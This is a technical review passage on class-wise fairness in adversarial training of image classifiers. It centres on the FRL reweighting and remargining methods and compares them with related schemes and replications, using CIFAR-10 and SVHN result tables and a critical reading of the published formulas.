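Simpler schemes give each class a single weight. Xu and colleagues include one as a baseline, which raises the loss weight of whichever class has the highest robust error on the training images. They describe it as a direct application of an older method by Agarwal and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 with a PreAct-ResNet18, it reduced worst-class natural error from 33.8% to 28.3% but raised average natural error from 15.5% to 19.2%. FRL (Reweight) did better on both, with 22.5% and 16.0%. The baseline lowered worst-class robust error by only 2.6 points, to 80.1%. On the wider WRN28 and on SVHN's house numbers, it lowered worst-class robust error by 0.1 to 1.6 points and slightly raised worst-class boundary error.

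Two likely handicaps are that the baseline relies on robust error alone and measures it on training images.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, borrowed their scheme from cost-sensitive learning, which gives some mistakes a higher cost and is common for data with rare classes. Every class starts with a weight γ of 1. After each epoch, the rule is

$$\gamma_c\leftarrow\gamma_c+\begin{cases}+0.05 & \text{if class } c\text{'s accuracy is at or below the average}\\-0.05 & \text{if it is above the average}\end{cases}$$

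Zhi and colleagues describe the accuracy in this rule as robust accuracy, though the original formula refers only to class-wise accuracy.

This rule has no tolerance, and a class 0.1 points below average gains as much weight as a class 30 points below, so the weights never settle. FRL's steps, by contrast, shrink as a class approaches its limit. The printed rule also has no lower bound, so the weight of a class that stayed above average for 20 epochs would reach zero and then go negative. In practice, the falling weight may pull the class's accuracy below average before then, and the weight would start to rise again.

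Benz and colleagues trained a ResNet56 on CIFAR-10 with these weights. Under adversarial training, the worst class's gap to the average in clean accuracy shrank from about 30 points to about 10, while average clean accuracy fell from 78.9% to 75%. Under attack, the worst class's gap shrank from more than 30 points to around 15, while average robust accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.2%. Cat, the most vulnerable class, gained only around 7 points of robust accuracy, so more than half of the roughly 16-point reduction in its gap came from the fall in the average.

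They also fixed cat's weight in advance and trained without attacks:

| Weight of cat | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat accuracy (%) | 83.7 | 84.1 | 84.6 | 93.1 | 97.0 |
| Overall accuracy (%) | 92.9 | 90.8 | 89.1 | 80.2 | 60.9 |

Increasing the weight of the cat class tenfold raised its accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered overall accuracy by 2.1 points. At a weight of 100, average accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 94% to about 57%. The gains at lower weights may have been small because a network that already fits its training images of cats has little loss left for the weight to multiply.

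In a follow-up, *Trade-off Between Accuracy, Robustness, and Fairness of Deep Classifiers*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weights instead, so weights that start at 1 stay positive. Each update raises or lowers a class's weight by 0.1%, depending on a moving average of its accuracy gap on validation images. The printed formula has the wrong sign. It would raise the weight of classes with above-average accuracy, but the text describes the opposite. Under attack, the worst class of an adversarially trained ResNet56 improved from 16.3% to 27.0%, while average robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 39.2%. The larger WRN-28-10 fared worse. Its worst class gained 3.4 points, while its average fell by 9.5 and its best class by 21.7.

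Li and Liu compared FRL (Reweight) with Benz and colleagues' 2020 weights on CIFAR-10, using the same hyperparameters for both. The figures are accuracies in percent, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack.

| Method | Average natural | Worst-class natural | Average robust | Worst-class robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.11 | 64.6 | 48.64 | 21.7 |
| FRL (Reweight) | 81.75 | 69.2 | 46.08 | 25.4 |
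| Weights of Benz and colleagues | 76.29 | 67.1 | 40.32 | 29.2 |

FRL has the better natural accuracy, both on average and for the worst class. For robust accuracy, the ranking depends on how much one values the worst class. FRL gains 3.7 points on the worst class and loses 2.6 on average, while the weights of Benz and colleagues gain 7.5 and lose 8.3. Li and Liu score methods by the relative gain of the worst class minus the relative loss of the average, which gives FRL 0.118 and the other scheme 0.175. Since the worst class starts from a much lower accuracy, each point it gains counts 2.2 times as much in this score as a point lost on average.

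## Remargining: training some classes against larger perturbations

Remargining, FRL's second tool for lowering a class's boundary error, gives the class a training margin larger than the test radius and leaves its weight unchanged. If the test radius is 8/255, for example, the network might train on deer images with perturbations of up to 12/255 or 16/255. Xu and colleagues adopted this method because extra weight on deer's boundary term had lowered its boundary error only by raising its natural error.

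### Why a larger training margin lowers boundary error

Let d(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify image x, with d(x) = 0 if the network already misclassifies it. At a test radius of ε₀, the boundary errors are the images with 0 < d(x) ≤ ε₀. To lower boundary error without raising natural error, training has to move the decision boundary more than ε₀ away from correctly classified images. Training at 8/255 lowers the loss at the worst point within 8/255 of each training image. Once the network classifies that point confidently, the image has little further effect on the weights, even if d(x) is only slightly above 8/255. Test images tend to lie closer to the boundary than training images, so many of them are still within 8/255 of it. A training margin of 16/255 keeps the loss high for longer and leaves more room for this difference between training and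 test images.

Xu and colleagues cite Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) in support of remargining, but that paper, *MMA Training*, describes a gap in the argument. The effect of a training step that lowers the worst-case loss depends on how the training margin compares with d(x), the distance from x to the decision boundary. If the two are equal, the step increases d(x). If the training margin is smaller, the step increases a lower bound on d(x). If it is larger, the step increases only an upper bound, and d(x) may shrink. For an image 4/255 from the boundary, a step that lowers the worst-case loss at a margin of 16/255 could move the boundary out to 6/255 or in to 3/255.

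Remargining applies mostly to images in the last situation. In the PGD-trained network from 2021, 74.7% of deer test images had d(x) of at most 8/255, so even a margin of 8/255 was too large for the guarantee to cover them. The share is probably lower for training images, which the network fits better, but a larger margin can only raise it. Ding and colleagues saw this problem when they trained on CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean limit of 2.5. After training, 37.8% of 500 randomly chosen training images lay within 0.05 of the boundary, compared with 20.4% under their own method, which sets each image's perturbation size to its current d(x). Later researchers disagree about whether hard classes need larger or smaller margins.

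Still, larger margins lower boundary error on average. Ding and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several margins and tested each network against a mix of direct PGD attacks and attacks made for other networks. The next table shows their results as errors in percent, converted from accuracies.

| Training margin | Natural error | Boundary error at 8/255 | Robust error at 8/255 | Robust error at 16/255 |
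|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 14.9 | 38.7 | 53.5 | 87.7 |
| 16/255 | 31.1 | 22.8 | 53.9 | 77.3 |
| raised gradually to 16/255 | 29.3 | 23.7 | 53.0 | 78.3 |
| 24/255 | 89.1 | 0.6 | 89.7 | 90.0 |
| raised gradually to 24/255 | 41.6 | 17.2 | 58.9 | 76.2 |

Doubling the margin lowered boundary error at 8/255 by 15.9 points but raised natural error by 16.3, so robust error barely changed at that radius and improved only under larger attacks. The network trained at 24/255 from the start has almost no boundary error because its accuracy is close to random guessing. Raising the margin gradually over 50 epochs avoided this collapse. FRL also raises margins gradually and starts from a network that is already robust, so it should be less likely to collapse than training with a large margin from scratch.

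### Why natural error rises

Training at 8/255 is meant to minimize average robust error at that radius. If it fully succeeded, no other training margin could give a lower error there, and any fall in average boundary error would come with at least as large a rise in natural error. Larger margins can therefore lower average robust error at 8/255 only to the extent that ordinary training misses the minimum. The results of Ding and colleagues suggest that this improvement is small, since the best of the larger margins lowered robust error by half a point.

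Natural error rises because a larger attack makes more of the image's information unusable. Suppose a linear classifier has to separate two classes using 100 weak cues and 25 strong ones. A weak cue averages 10/255 for one class and −10/255 for the other, a strong cue averages 30/255 and −30/255, and each varies independently with a standard deviation of 150/255. An attack of size ε can shift every cue by ε towards the other class. The classifier with the lowest robust error at ε therefore weights each cue in proportion to

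$$\max(0,\,s_k-\epsilon)$$

where s_k is 10/255 or 30/255. At a training margin of 8/255, the weak cues keep a small weight. At 16/255 they get none, because the attack can reverse them.

At a test radius of 8/255, the first classifier has a natural error of 13.5% and a boundary error of 9.3%. The second has 15.9% and 7.3%. The larger margin raises natural error by 2.4 points and lowers boundary error by 2.0, much as in the real networks.

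A very large margin can also cover changes that alter what the picture shows. Xu and colleagues also cite *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), who trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with margins from 0 to 0.4 of the pixel range. Robust accuracy rose steadily with the margin, but the networks became less likely to detect when a digit had really become a different one.

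To test this, one of the researchers edited digits by hand, changing no pixel by more than 0.4, until they seemed to show a different digit. In 88% of cases, at least 70% of the human evaluators agreed on a new label. A network proven to be at least 87% accurate under changes up to that limit matched the humans on only 12% of the 50 edited digits. The proof was still correct, because it measured accuracy against the original labels.

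These experiments are only indirectly relevant to remargining. Tramèr and colleagues mention lower accuracy on ordinary images only in passing, citing other work, and a change of 0.4 is almost 13 times 8/255. However, they also cite earlier work on colour photographs with much smaller changes. In one case, a change of 16/255 was enough to make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and shower curtains are also a class in ImageNet. In another, changes of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. Some limit on the training margin is therefore sensible, even for a class that stays far over its tolerance.

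### The margin update

FRL gives every class its own training margin, ε_i, which starts at the test radius. After each check on the validation images, the new margin is

$$\epsilon_i\leftarrow\min\Big(\tfrac{16}{255},\;\epsilon_i\exp\big(\alpha_2\,(R_{\text{bndy}}(f,i)-\tau_2)\big)\Big)$$

where the minimum expresses the cap that Xu and colleagues set at 16/255. FRL continues to measure boundary error at the test radius, 8/255. If it measured the error at the training margin, a larger margin would itself raise the measured error and trigger a further increase.

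FRL (Remargin) uses this update instead of updating the boundary multiplier. That multiplier stays at zero for every class, so the boundary term has the same weight for all classes and differs only in the size of its attack. The natural-error multipliers work as before. FRL (Reweight+Remargin) makes both boundary updates, so a class over its limit gets a larger attack and a larger weight on the loss from that attack.

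The margin does not appear in the Lagrangian of the constrained problem. A multiplier weights a constraint violation, whereas a new margin changes the surrogate loss for the boundary error. Xu and colleagues therefore justify the method by its results rather than by the max-min game. A practical advantage is that the margin can't become negative, because the exponential is always positive.

As printed, the rule compares a class's boundary error with the tolerance alone, but the constraint compares it with the average plus the tolerance. This makes a large difference, as the following table shows. Both versions use a rate of 0.05, a tolerance of 5 points, and the PGD-trained network's boundary errors for deer (53.9%) and car (28.2%), all held fixed. The second version, which follows the constraint, also subtracts the average, which is 40.9% in the paper's main results.

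| Version of the rule | Class | Change in margin per update | Updates needed to reach 16/255 | Margin after 40 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | deer | +2.5% | about 28 | 16/255 |
| As printed | car | +1.2% | about 60 | 12.7/255 |
| Average subtracted | deer | +0.4% | about 170 | 9.4/255 |
| Average subtracted | car | −0.9% | never | 5.6/255 |

Under the rule as printed, the exponent for deer is 0.05 × (0.539 − 0.05) = 0.0245, and the margin doubles after ln 2/0.0245 ≈ 28 updates. With the average subtracted, the exponent is 0.05 × (0.539 − 0.409 − 0.05) = 0.004. With the lower average in the class table, 39.1%, deer's margin would reach the cap sooner, after about 140 updates.

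The printed rule enlarges the margin of every class with a boundary error above 5%. This includes all ten classes, since the lowest boundary error in the table is 28.2%, for car. Lower errors during training would slow this growth but probably not stop it, since the network that Ding and colleagues trained at 16/255 still had an average boundary error of 22.8%. If errors stayed fixed, margins were updated once per epoch and the rate was cut tenfold every 40 epochs, as is usual, six classes would reach the cap and the other four would end between 13.4/255 and 15.4/255. The result would be close to ordinary adversarial training at 16/255 for all classes. That is a poor way to make classes more equal, because Ma, Wang and Liu found in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* that increasing the perturbation radius for all classes improves average robustness but reduces fairness.

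Subtracting the average solves this problem but raises two others. Car's margin would fall below the test radius unless the code prevents it, which would narrow the gap partly by making cars less robust. Deer's margin would also grow very slowly and, because the rate shrinks, would never exceed 9.6/255 if the errors stayed fixed, so the cap of 16/255 would have no effect.

It is unclear which version the code uses. Xu and colleagues link to the code as a Google Drive folder, and the paper gives conflicting clues. An early draft left the average out of both the multiplier updates and the margin update, even though its constraints included it. The published version adds it only to the multiplier updates, which suggests that leaving it out of the margin update was an oversight. The small increase in natural error also favours the version with the average, since margins near 16/255 for all ten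 classes would probably have raised the error by more than the one or two points that Xu and colleagues report. On the other hand, a cap of 16/255 makes more sense if margins often grow that far.

### Larger margins for deer

In the second half of the deer experiment, Xu and colleagues trained networks with deer's margin set from 1 to 2.5 times the original 8/255 and left the other classes at 8/255. As deer's margin grew, its boundary error fell, and they state that its natural error did not rise. If so, deer's robust error fell at least as much as its boundary error, which extra weight on the boundary term had failed to achieve. The largest margin, 20/255, is above FRL's own cap, so FRL could not use the whole range. As with the weights, the evidence is a plot for one class in one dataset.

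This result seems to conflict with the rise in natural error that Ding and colleagues found, and with Xu and colleagues' finding that FRL raises average natural error by 1 to 2 points. Unlike in Ding and colleagues' work, only one class got a larger margin here. The boundary can then move away from deer and towards the classes that resemble it, whereas enlarging every class's margin strengthens opposing pressures on the boundary, so no class gains much room.

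A small example shows how this could work. Suppose deer and horse images lie along a line, with bell-shaped distributions centred at 16/255 for deer and −16/255 for horse, each with a standard deviation of 10/255. The network answers "deer" above some threshold, and training picks the threshold that gives the fewest errors when each class is attacked up to its training margin. With equal margins, the threshold is at zero. With a margin of 16/255 for deer and 8/255 for horse, it shifts by half the difference between the margins, to −4/255. The errors below are percentages at a test radius of 8/255.

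| Error | Both margins 8/255 | Deer 16/255, horse 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Deer, natural | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Deer, boundary | 15.7 | 9.2 |
| Horse, natural | 5.5 | 11.5 |
| Horse, boundary | 15.7 | 22.9 |
| Average, natural | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Average, robust | 21.2 | 23.0 |

Deer improves on both errors, but average natural error rises by 1.4 points because horse's natural error rises by more than deer's falls. In a real network, losing weak cues would also push deer's natural error up. If that roughly cancelled the improvement, deer's natural error would stay level, as Xu and colleagues observed. The example differs from FRL in that it trains on errors under attack, as PGD training does, whereas FRL's boundary term ignores the true label.

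The finding about the average also comes from a different experiment. Full FRL training changes the natural weights too, and it can enlarge the margins of several classes at once. If deer's natural error stayed the same and that of each of the other nine classes rose by 1.1 to 2.2 points, average natural error would rise by 1 to 2 points. Deer's gain in the plot is therefore compatible with other classes getting worse, and a fair test of remargining has to count both.

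In the 2022 replication, Hardy enlarged the attack margin for classes that performed poorly. This narrowed the gaps between classes but reduced performance somewhat. The weakest classes did not become more robust, so the robustness gap must have narrowed because stronger classes became less robust. This was the only result that differed from the original paper. Hardy explains in *Fair Robust Modeling*, the notes to the code, that the replication used a simple network and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. This makes it a weak test of the CIFAR-10 results. Hardy also had difficulty tuning the settings thoroughly, and remargining may need more careful tuning than reweighting because too large a margin can ruin a network.

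## What the experiments found, and whether the constraints hold on test data

The main test of FRL is still Xu and colleagues' own experiments. They trained two networks, PreAct-ResNet18 and the wider WRN28, each on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. For each of the four pairs of network and dataset, they tried reweighting, remargining and the two combined, setting both tolerances to 5 points and then to 7, for a total of 24 FRL networks.

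Each run started from an already robust network and used 300 validation images per class. The network's learning rate began at 0.001 and fell tenfold every 40 epochs, at the same time as the rate for the multipliers. Xu and colleagues measured boundary and robust errors with a PGD attack at 8/255, so the true errors may be somewhat higher for every method.

### Worst-class errors in the four settings

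On CIFAR-10 with the PreAct-ResNet18 and tolerances of 5 points, the errors in percent were:

| Method | Worst natural | Worst boundary | Worst robust | Average natural | Average boundary | Average robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 33.8 | 55.9 | 82.7 | 15.5 | 40.9 | 56.4 |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 1 | 31.2 | 64.6 | 84.7 | 14.6 | 43.1 | 57.7 |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 39.1 | 49.5 | 77.6 | 19.6 | 29.9 | 49.3 |
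| FRL (Reweight) | 22.5 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 16.0 | 41.6 | 57.6 |
| FRL (Remargin) | 24.9 | 50.6 | 75.5 | 16.9 | 35.0 | 51.9 |
| FRL (Reweight+Remargin) | 26.8 | 44.5 | 69.5 | 17.0 | 35.7 | 52.7 |

Combining reweighting with remargining lowered worst-class robust error from 82.7% under PGD training to 69.5%, which was still much higher than the other classes' errors. A class's robust error is the sum of its natural and boundary errors, and no class had a natural error above 26.8% or a boundary error above 44.5%. The worst class must therefore have had a natural error of at least 25.0% and a boundary error of at least 42.7%, so it was the worst or nearly the worst on both. Xu and colleagues do not name the class, but it is most likely cat, which had by far the highest robust error to begin with.

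In the other three settings, worst-class robust error was as follows, with the average robust error in brackets:

| Method | CIFAR-10, WRN28 | SVHN, ResNet18 | SVHN, WRN28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 78.8 (52.2) | 73.7 (46.4) | 71.2 (46.7) |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 1 | 76.7 (52.8) | 78.3 (48.0) | 73.3 (48.1) |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 71.8 (47.3) | 76.6 (43.1) | 70.6 (42.7) |
| FRL (Reweight) | 76.8 (54.4) | 69.7 (46.1) | 70.7 (46.7) |
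| FRL (Remargin) | 70.5 (53.5) | 67.0 (48.9) | 65.5 (49.2) |
| FRL (Reweight+Remargin) | 67.1 (53.2) | 64.0 (43.9) | 63.1 (46.8) |

Combining reweighting and remargining gave the lowest worst-class robust error in all four settings, between 8 and 13 points below PGD training. But on CIFAR-10 with WRN28, TRADES at 1/λ = 6 had a worst-class robust error of 71.8% without any fairness method, so weighting robustness more heavily for every class was enough to get more than half of FRL's 11.7-point improvement over PGD training. TRADES also had a lower worst-class boundary error there, 45.7% against 46.7%. FRL's advantage came from its worst-class natural error, which was 25.0% against 29.1% for TRADES.

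When all multipliers are zero and all margins equal the test radius, FRL's loss is the TRADES loss at 1/λ = 1. Xu and colleagues do not report FRL with the boundary term at six times that weight for all classes, so it is unknown whether the two gains would add up. They also do not report a control network trained for the same extra epochs with its multipliers fixed at zero, which would separate the effect of the fairness rules from the effect of further training with a different loss.

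On SVHN with the ResNet18, average natural error fell from 9.4% under PGD training to 7.7% under the combination of reweighting and remargining. Xu and colleagues suggest that the large improvement in the worst class may be the reason. But worst-class natural error fell by 7.0 points, which, with ten classes, explains only 0.7 points of the 1.7-point drop in the average. Other digits must have improved too, and extra training is one possible cause.

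The comparison between reweighting and remargining is more reliable, because each pair of runs shares a starting point and a schedule. Remargining gave the lower worst-class boundary error in all eight pairs (four settings, two tolerances), by 3.5 to 6.8 points. Reweighting alone had little effect on it. With tolerances of 5 points, reweighting changed worst-class boundary error by −1.7, +0.3, +2.5 and −0.4 points relative to PGD training across the four settings. This fits the deer experiment, in which extra boundary weight mostly turned boundary errors into natural ones.

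Adding the boundary weights on top of larger margins lowered worst-class boundary error by a further 2 to 6 points on CIFAR-10, but made little difference or slightly raised it on SVHN. Extra weight may be more useful once the larger attack keeps the loss on a class high, but the SVHN results do not support this as a general rule.

### Checking the constraints

FRL promises more than a better worst class, because its constraints also limit how far any class may exceed the average. The class with the highest error is also the one furthest above the average, so subtracting the average from the worst-class error is enough to check all ten constraints of one kind. For the combination on CIFAR-10 with the ResNet18, the excess is

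$$26.8-17.0=9.8\ \text{(natural)},\qquad 44.5-35.7=8.8\ \text{(boundary)}$$

Both are well above the 5-point tolerance. The same subtraction for the other networks gives the excesses below, in percentage points, with natural error first and boundary error second.

| Method | Tolerance | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, WRN28 | SVHN, ResNet18 | SVHN, WRN28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | none | 18.3 / 15.0 | 15.3 / 14.9 | 10.4 / 16.9 | 8.7 / 18.8 |
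| Reweight | 5 | 6.5 / 12.6 | 8.7 / 13.3 | 5.4 / 18.2 | 5.6 / 18.0 |
| Remargin | 5 | 8.0 / 15.6 | 9.5 / 11.5 | 8.2 / 9.9 | 5.0 / 11.3 |
| Reweight+Remargin | 5 | 9.8 / 8.8 | 9.6 / 8.9 | 5.1 / 15.0 | 4.8 / 13.7 |
| Reweight | 7 | 7.7 / 16.8 | 9.7 / 14.6 | 5.6 / 17.0 | 5.3 / 15.1 |
| Remargin | 7 | 9.1 / 14.2 | 9.5 / 11.1 | 5.7 / 13.7 | 6.3 / 12.4 |
| Reweight+Remargin | 7 | 9.6 / 11.6 | 9.8 / 10.5 | 7.1 / 14.7 | 5.7 / 10.3 |

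None of the 24 FRL networks meets the boundary limit on test data, so none satisfies all the constraints that define FRL. All 12 CIFAR-10 networks also miss the natural limit, while seven of the 12 SVHN networks meet it, one of them exactly at 5.0. Xu and colleagues do not claim that the constraints hold on test data. They judge the variants by their worst-class errors and write that reweighting does not equalise the boundary errors adequately.

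FRL brought most networks closer to the limits. Under PGD training, the ResNet18's natural error on CIFAR-10 exceeded a 5-point limit by 13.3 points, and combining reweighting with remargining cut the excess to 4.8 points.

In a few cases the worst class improved but fell further behind the average. Remargining with a 5-point tolerance lowered the ResNet18's worst-class boundary error from 55.9% to 50.6%, but it lowered the average slightly more, so the excess over the average rose from 15.0 to 15.6 points. The remargined network is therefore slightly less fair than the original under the constraint, though still preferable if the goal is to do best on the weakest class.

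The published average errors for SVHN are inconsistent. For PGD training, the errors of the ten digits average 11.7% natural and 54.6% robust, but the averages in the main results are 9.4% and 46.4%. The worst-class errors match. The digit 1 is the most common in SVHN and has the lowest errors, so an average over images should be lower than an average over digits. However, weighting the errors by the digit counts in the test set gives roughly 10.7% and 52.1%, which explains only part of the difference.

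If the averages for the FRL networks are too low by as much as the averages over digits suggest, 11 of the 12 SVHN networks would meet the natural limit and three would meet the boundary limit. The CIFAR-10 check is not sensitive to this, because CIFAR-10's classes are equally large and the two sets of averages differ by less than two points.

The results also contain smaller inconsistencies. No class's robust error can exceed the sum of the highest natural error and the highest boundary error, but in five of the 40 published rows the worst robust error exceeds it by up to 1.3 points. Differences of a point between methods are therefore not worth interpreting.

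### Why training fell short of the limits

Algorithm 1 is supposed to repeat until the network satisfies every constraint on the validation images. Most of the networks probably had not done so when training ended, though Xu and colleagues do not report the validation errors. Overfitting to the validation images probably explains little of the shortfall on the test set, because those images influence training only through ten natural multipliers and ten or twenty boundary multipliers and margins. That leaves little room to overfit 3,000 images. Test excesses of 12 to 18 points are also too far above a 5-point limit to come from chance differences between the two sets of images.

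The schedule makes this outcome likely. If the multipliers change once per epoch, the shrinking update rates add up to about 2.2 over the whole run, so a class that stays 10 points over its limit ends with a multiplier of about 0.22, however long training continues. FRL's penalty is therefore limited, and the network can minimize its training loss while a class is still over its limit.

This also explains why the tolerance hardly matters. Lowering it from 7 points to 5 adds 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 to each update, or about 0.044 to the final multiplier of a class that stays over both limits. In remargining, this makes the final margin about 4.5% larger, so a margin of 8/255 would become less than 8.4/255. In the published results, the stricter tolerance gave a smaller boundary excess in six of 12 comparisons and a larger one in the other six, as expected if the setting has almost no effect. It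 did slightly better on natural error, where the excess was smaller in eight comparisons, larger in three and tied in one.

A slower decay of the update rate would let the multipliers grow further, but these experiments do not show whether a network of this size can meet the limits without levelling down.

### How noisy a class error is

An error rate measured on n images has a statistical standard error of

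$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where p is the true error. (This is the usual measure of sampling uncertainty, unrelated to the "standard error" in the 2021 paper, which means natural error.) With 300 validation images and a boundary error of 40%, it is √(0.24/300), or 2.8 points. A 5-point tolerance is less than twice that.

Sampling noise is a bigger problem with ten classes than with one, because a high measured error in any class can trigger an adjustment. Suppose a network were perfectly fair, with a true boundary error of 36% in every class. With 300 images per class, the highest measured error would typically be about 4.3 points above the average, and at least one class would exceed the 5-point limit about one time in four. FRL would then raise that class's weight or margin even though its true error was no higher than the others'.

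More validation images would reduce the standard error, but they have to come out of the training set. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so using 300 for validation takes 6% of them. Getting the standard error down to 1 percentage point at an error of 40% would take 2,400 images per class, almost half.

The CIFAR-10 test set is larger, with 1,000 images per class, and the fair network's highest class error on it would be only about 2.3 points above the average. Sampling noise therefore probably doesn't explain the boundary violations on CIFAR-10. The smallest, from the combination on WRN28 with tolerances of 7 points, is 3.5 points over the limit, with a standard error of about 1.5. Some of the natural violations are less certain. Reweighting on the ResNet18 is only 1.5 points over the 5-point limit and 0.7 over the 7-point limit, with a standard error of about 1.3. On SVHN, natural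 excesses of 4.8, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.4 points are also too close to the 5-point limit to tell which networks meet it.

Sampling is only one source of uncertainty, since training the same network again gives different class errors. Xu and colleagues report a single figure for each method, with no spread over repeated runs, but their paper happens to contain two sets of results for a PGD-trained WRN28 on CIFAR-10:

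| Worst-class error | In the class tables | In the main results |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 26.2 | 29.3 |
| Boundary | 58.1 | 53.0 |
| Robust | 77.2 | 78.8 |

The two networks' errors differ by up to 5 points, although method, architecture and dataset are nominally the same. Combining reweighting and remargining gives a worst-class natural error of 25.0%, which is 4.3 points lower than one network's and only 1.2 lower than the other's. Boundary error falls by 6.3 or 11.4 points, depending on the network. Worst-class robust error falls by at least 10 points in both comparisons, so that result is much more reliable than the split between natural and boundary error. The 4.7-point advantage over TRADES at 1/λ = 6 is no larger than the change a second run might produce.

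Datasets with many classes have far fewer images per class. CIFAR-100, for example, has 100 classes, each with 500 training images and 100 test images. If FRL set aside the same 6% of training data for validation, it would have 30 images per class. The standard error could then reach 9 points, too large to reliably check a 5-point tolerance. Setting aside 300 images per class would use up 60% of the training data.

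CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so each image changes a class's accuracy by one percentage point. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared nine training methods on this dataset and found worst-class robust accuracies between 1% and 4% under AutoAttack, a difference of three images between the best and worst methods. In its Tiny-ImageNet results, each image counts for 2 points, because that dataset has only 50 evaluation images per class.

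### An independent replication

Hardy's replication, published in *ReScience C* in May 2022, is the closest thing to an independent repetition, which would guard against luck in a single set of runs. It won an Outstanding Paper Award in a reproducibility challenge. Hardy reimplemented the method from the paper's description, so the replication tests whether the published idea works but doesn't check the original code.

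Hardy reproduced the underlying problem, finding that adversarial training created gaps between classes in both accuracy and robustness and widened existing ones. Reweighting narrowed these gaps, but larger margins did not make the weakest classes more robust. In the original experiments, remargining was the part of FRL that lowered worst-class boundary error. It did so in all eight comparisons with reweighting, so the replication conflicts with the most consistent original result.

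Both findings may be right, because a margin that suits photographs may be too large for the simpler pictures of Fashion-MNIST. The original authors did not respond when Hardy sent them a draft, so the disagreement remains unexplained.

### Different weak classes in training and testing

The choice of images used to find the weak classes matters as much as their number. Jin and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a WideResNet-28-10 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, using both training and test images. The class with the lowest robust accuracy on the training images was not the one with the lowest on the test images. A method that weights classes by their training performance can therefore prioritize the wrong class.

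They then measured how well the two sets of class accuracies agree, using the covariance and the Kendall rank correlation. The rank correlation is the number of class pairs that come in the same order in both sets, minus the number that come in opposite orders, divided by the total of 45 pairs. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, and swapping two neighbouring classes in one of them lowers it to 0.96. Fine-tuning with FRL reduced the agreement, as did fine-tuning with FAAL, a 2024 method that trains against the least favourable mix of classes. Jin and colleagues' own method, which penalises the overall pattern of confusions between classes, kept the agreement considerably higher.

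Some loss of agreement is expected when fair training succeeds, because class accuracies move closer together and small random differences then decide their order. But this cannot fully explain the loss here. On a similar network, the WRN-34-10, the best and worst classes were still 40 points apart after FRL and 42 after both FAAL and the method of Jin and colleagues. With such similar ranges, noise alone should disturb the three rankings to a similar degree, unless the classes are bunched differently within the range.

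Jin and colleagues blame the use of training performance, and they list FRL among the methods that weight classes by their robust performance on the training set. But in the 2021 paper, FRL's multipliers and margins are adjusted according to errors on the 300 held-out images per class, and only the simple baseline relies on training data. Jin and colleagues ran FRL's public code, which may differ from the paper, but they do not mention such a difference.

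Another problem with their explanation is that their own method also computes its confusion matrix on the training images, so measuring classes on training data does not by itself make the two rankings differ.

The extra weight is a more plausible cause. A large network can lower its loss on a heavily weighted class partly by memorising that class's training images, which raises accuracy more on those images than on new ones. Jin and colleagues found that a PreAct-ResNet18's average AutoAttack accuracy was 7.5 points higher on training images than on test images after PGD training, and 6.1 points higher after TRADES. If reweighting makes this gap several points larger for some classes than for others, classes with similar robust errors can easily swap ranks. In the 2021 class table, for example, the robust errors of bird and dog are 2 points apart.

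FRL updates its multipliers using held-out images, so memorising the training images does not count as progress. If the model improved only on cat's training images, cat's multiplier would keep rising. The model can still memorise those images.

Jin and colleagues also derive an upper limit on worst-class robust error for new images from the confusions on training images. One part of it grows with

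$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m-8d}}$$

where d is the number of classes and m the number of training images in the smallest class. On CIFAR-10, with d = 10 and m = 5,000, this is about 0.045, though large factors that depend on the network multiply it. On CIFAR-100, m is 500 and 8d is 800, so the expression under the root is negative and the theorem gives no limit at all. There, only held-out images can show which classes are weak, and there are very few of them to spare.

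## Other ways to impose fairness: penalties, budgets and augmented Lagrangians

FRL raises a class's penalty for as long as the class stays over its limit. A simpler approach is to add one penalty to the loss and give it a fixed weight. Ma and colleagues do this in a method called Fairly Adversarial Training (FAT), which penalises the variance of the classes' losses under attack:

$$\min_f\; R_{\text{adv}}(f)+\beta\,\frac{1}{Y}\sum_{i}\big(R_{\text{adv}}(f,i)-\bar R_{\text{adv}}(f)\big)^2$$

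Here R_adv(f, i) is the average loss on attacked images of class i, the bar marks the mean over the Y classes, and the user chooses β before training. The penalty covers the whole loss under attack, so, unlike FRL, it cannot treat natural and boundary error separately.

### Larger margins and the variance penalty

An experiment with larger training margins motivated the penalty. Ma and colleagues trained three networks with PGD at margins from 4/255 to 16/255. The table shows robust accuracy in percent for a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, under a one-step attack at 16/255. The last column gives the standard deviation across all ten classes in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the variance they report.

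| Training margin | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0 | 17.5 | 39.9 | 34.2 | 28.9 | 11.1 |
| 8/255 | 10.9 | 16.7 | 49.6 | 53.5 | 37.7 | 15.4 |
| 12/255 | 8.9 | 13.7 | 50.4 | 60.4 | 39.4 | 17.7 |
| 16/255 | 7.8 | 13.7 | 51.4 | 62.4 | 41.3 | 19.7 |

The larger margin raised the average by 12 points but lowered the weak classes, cat and deer, by about 4 points each. Ma and colleagues found the same growth in variance with other networks and attacks.

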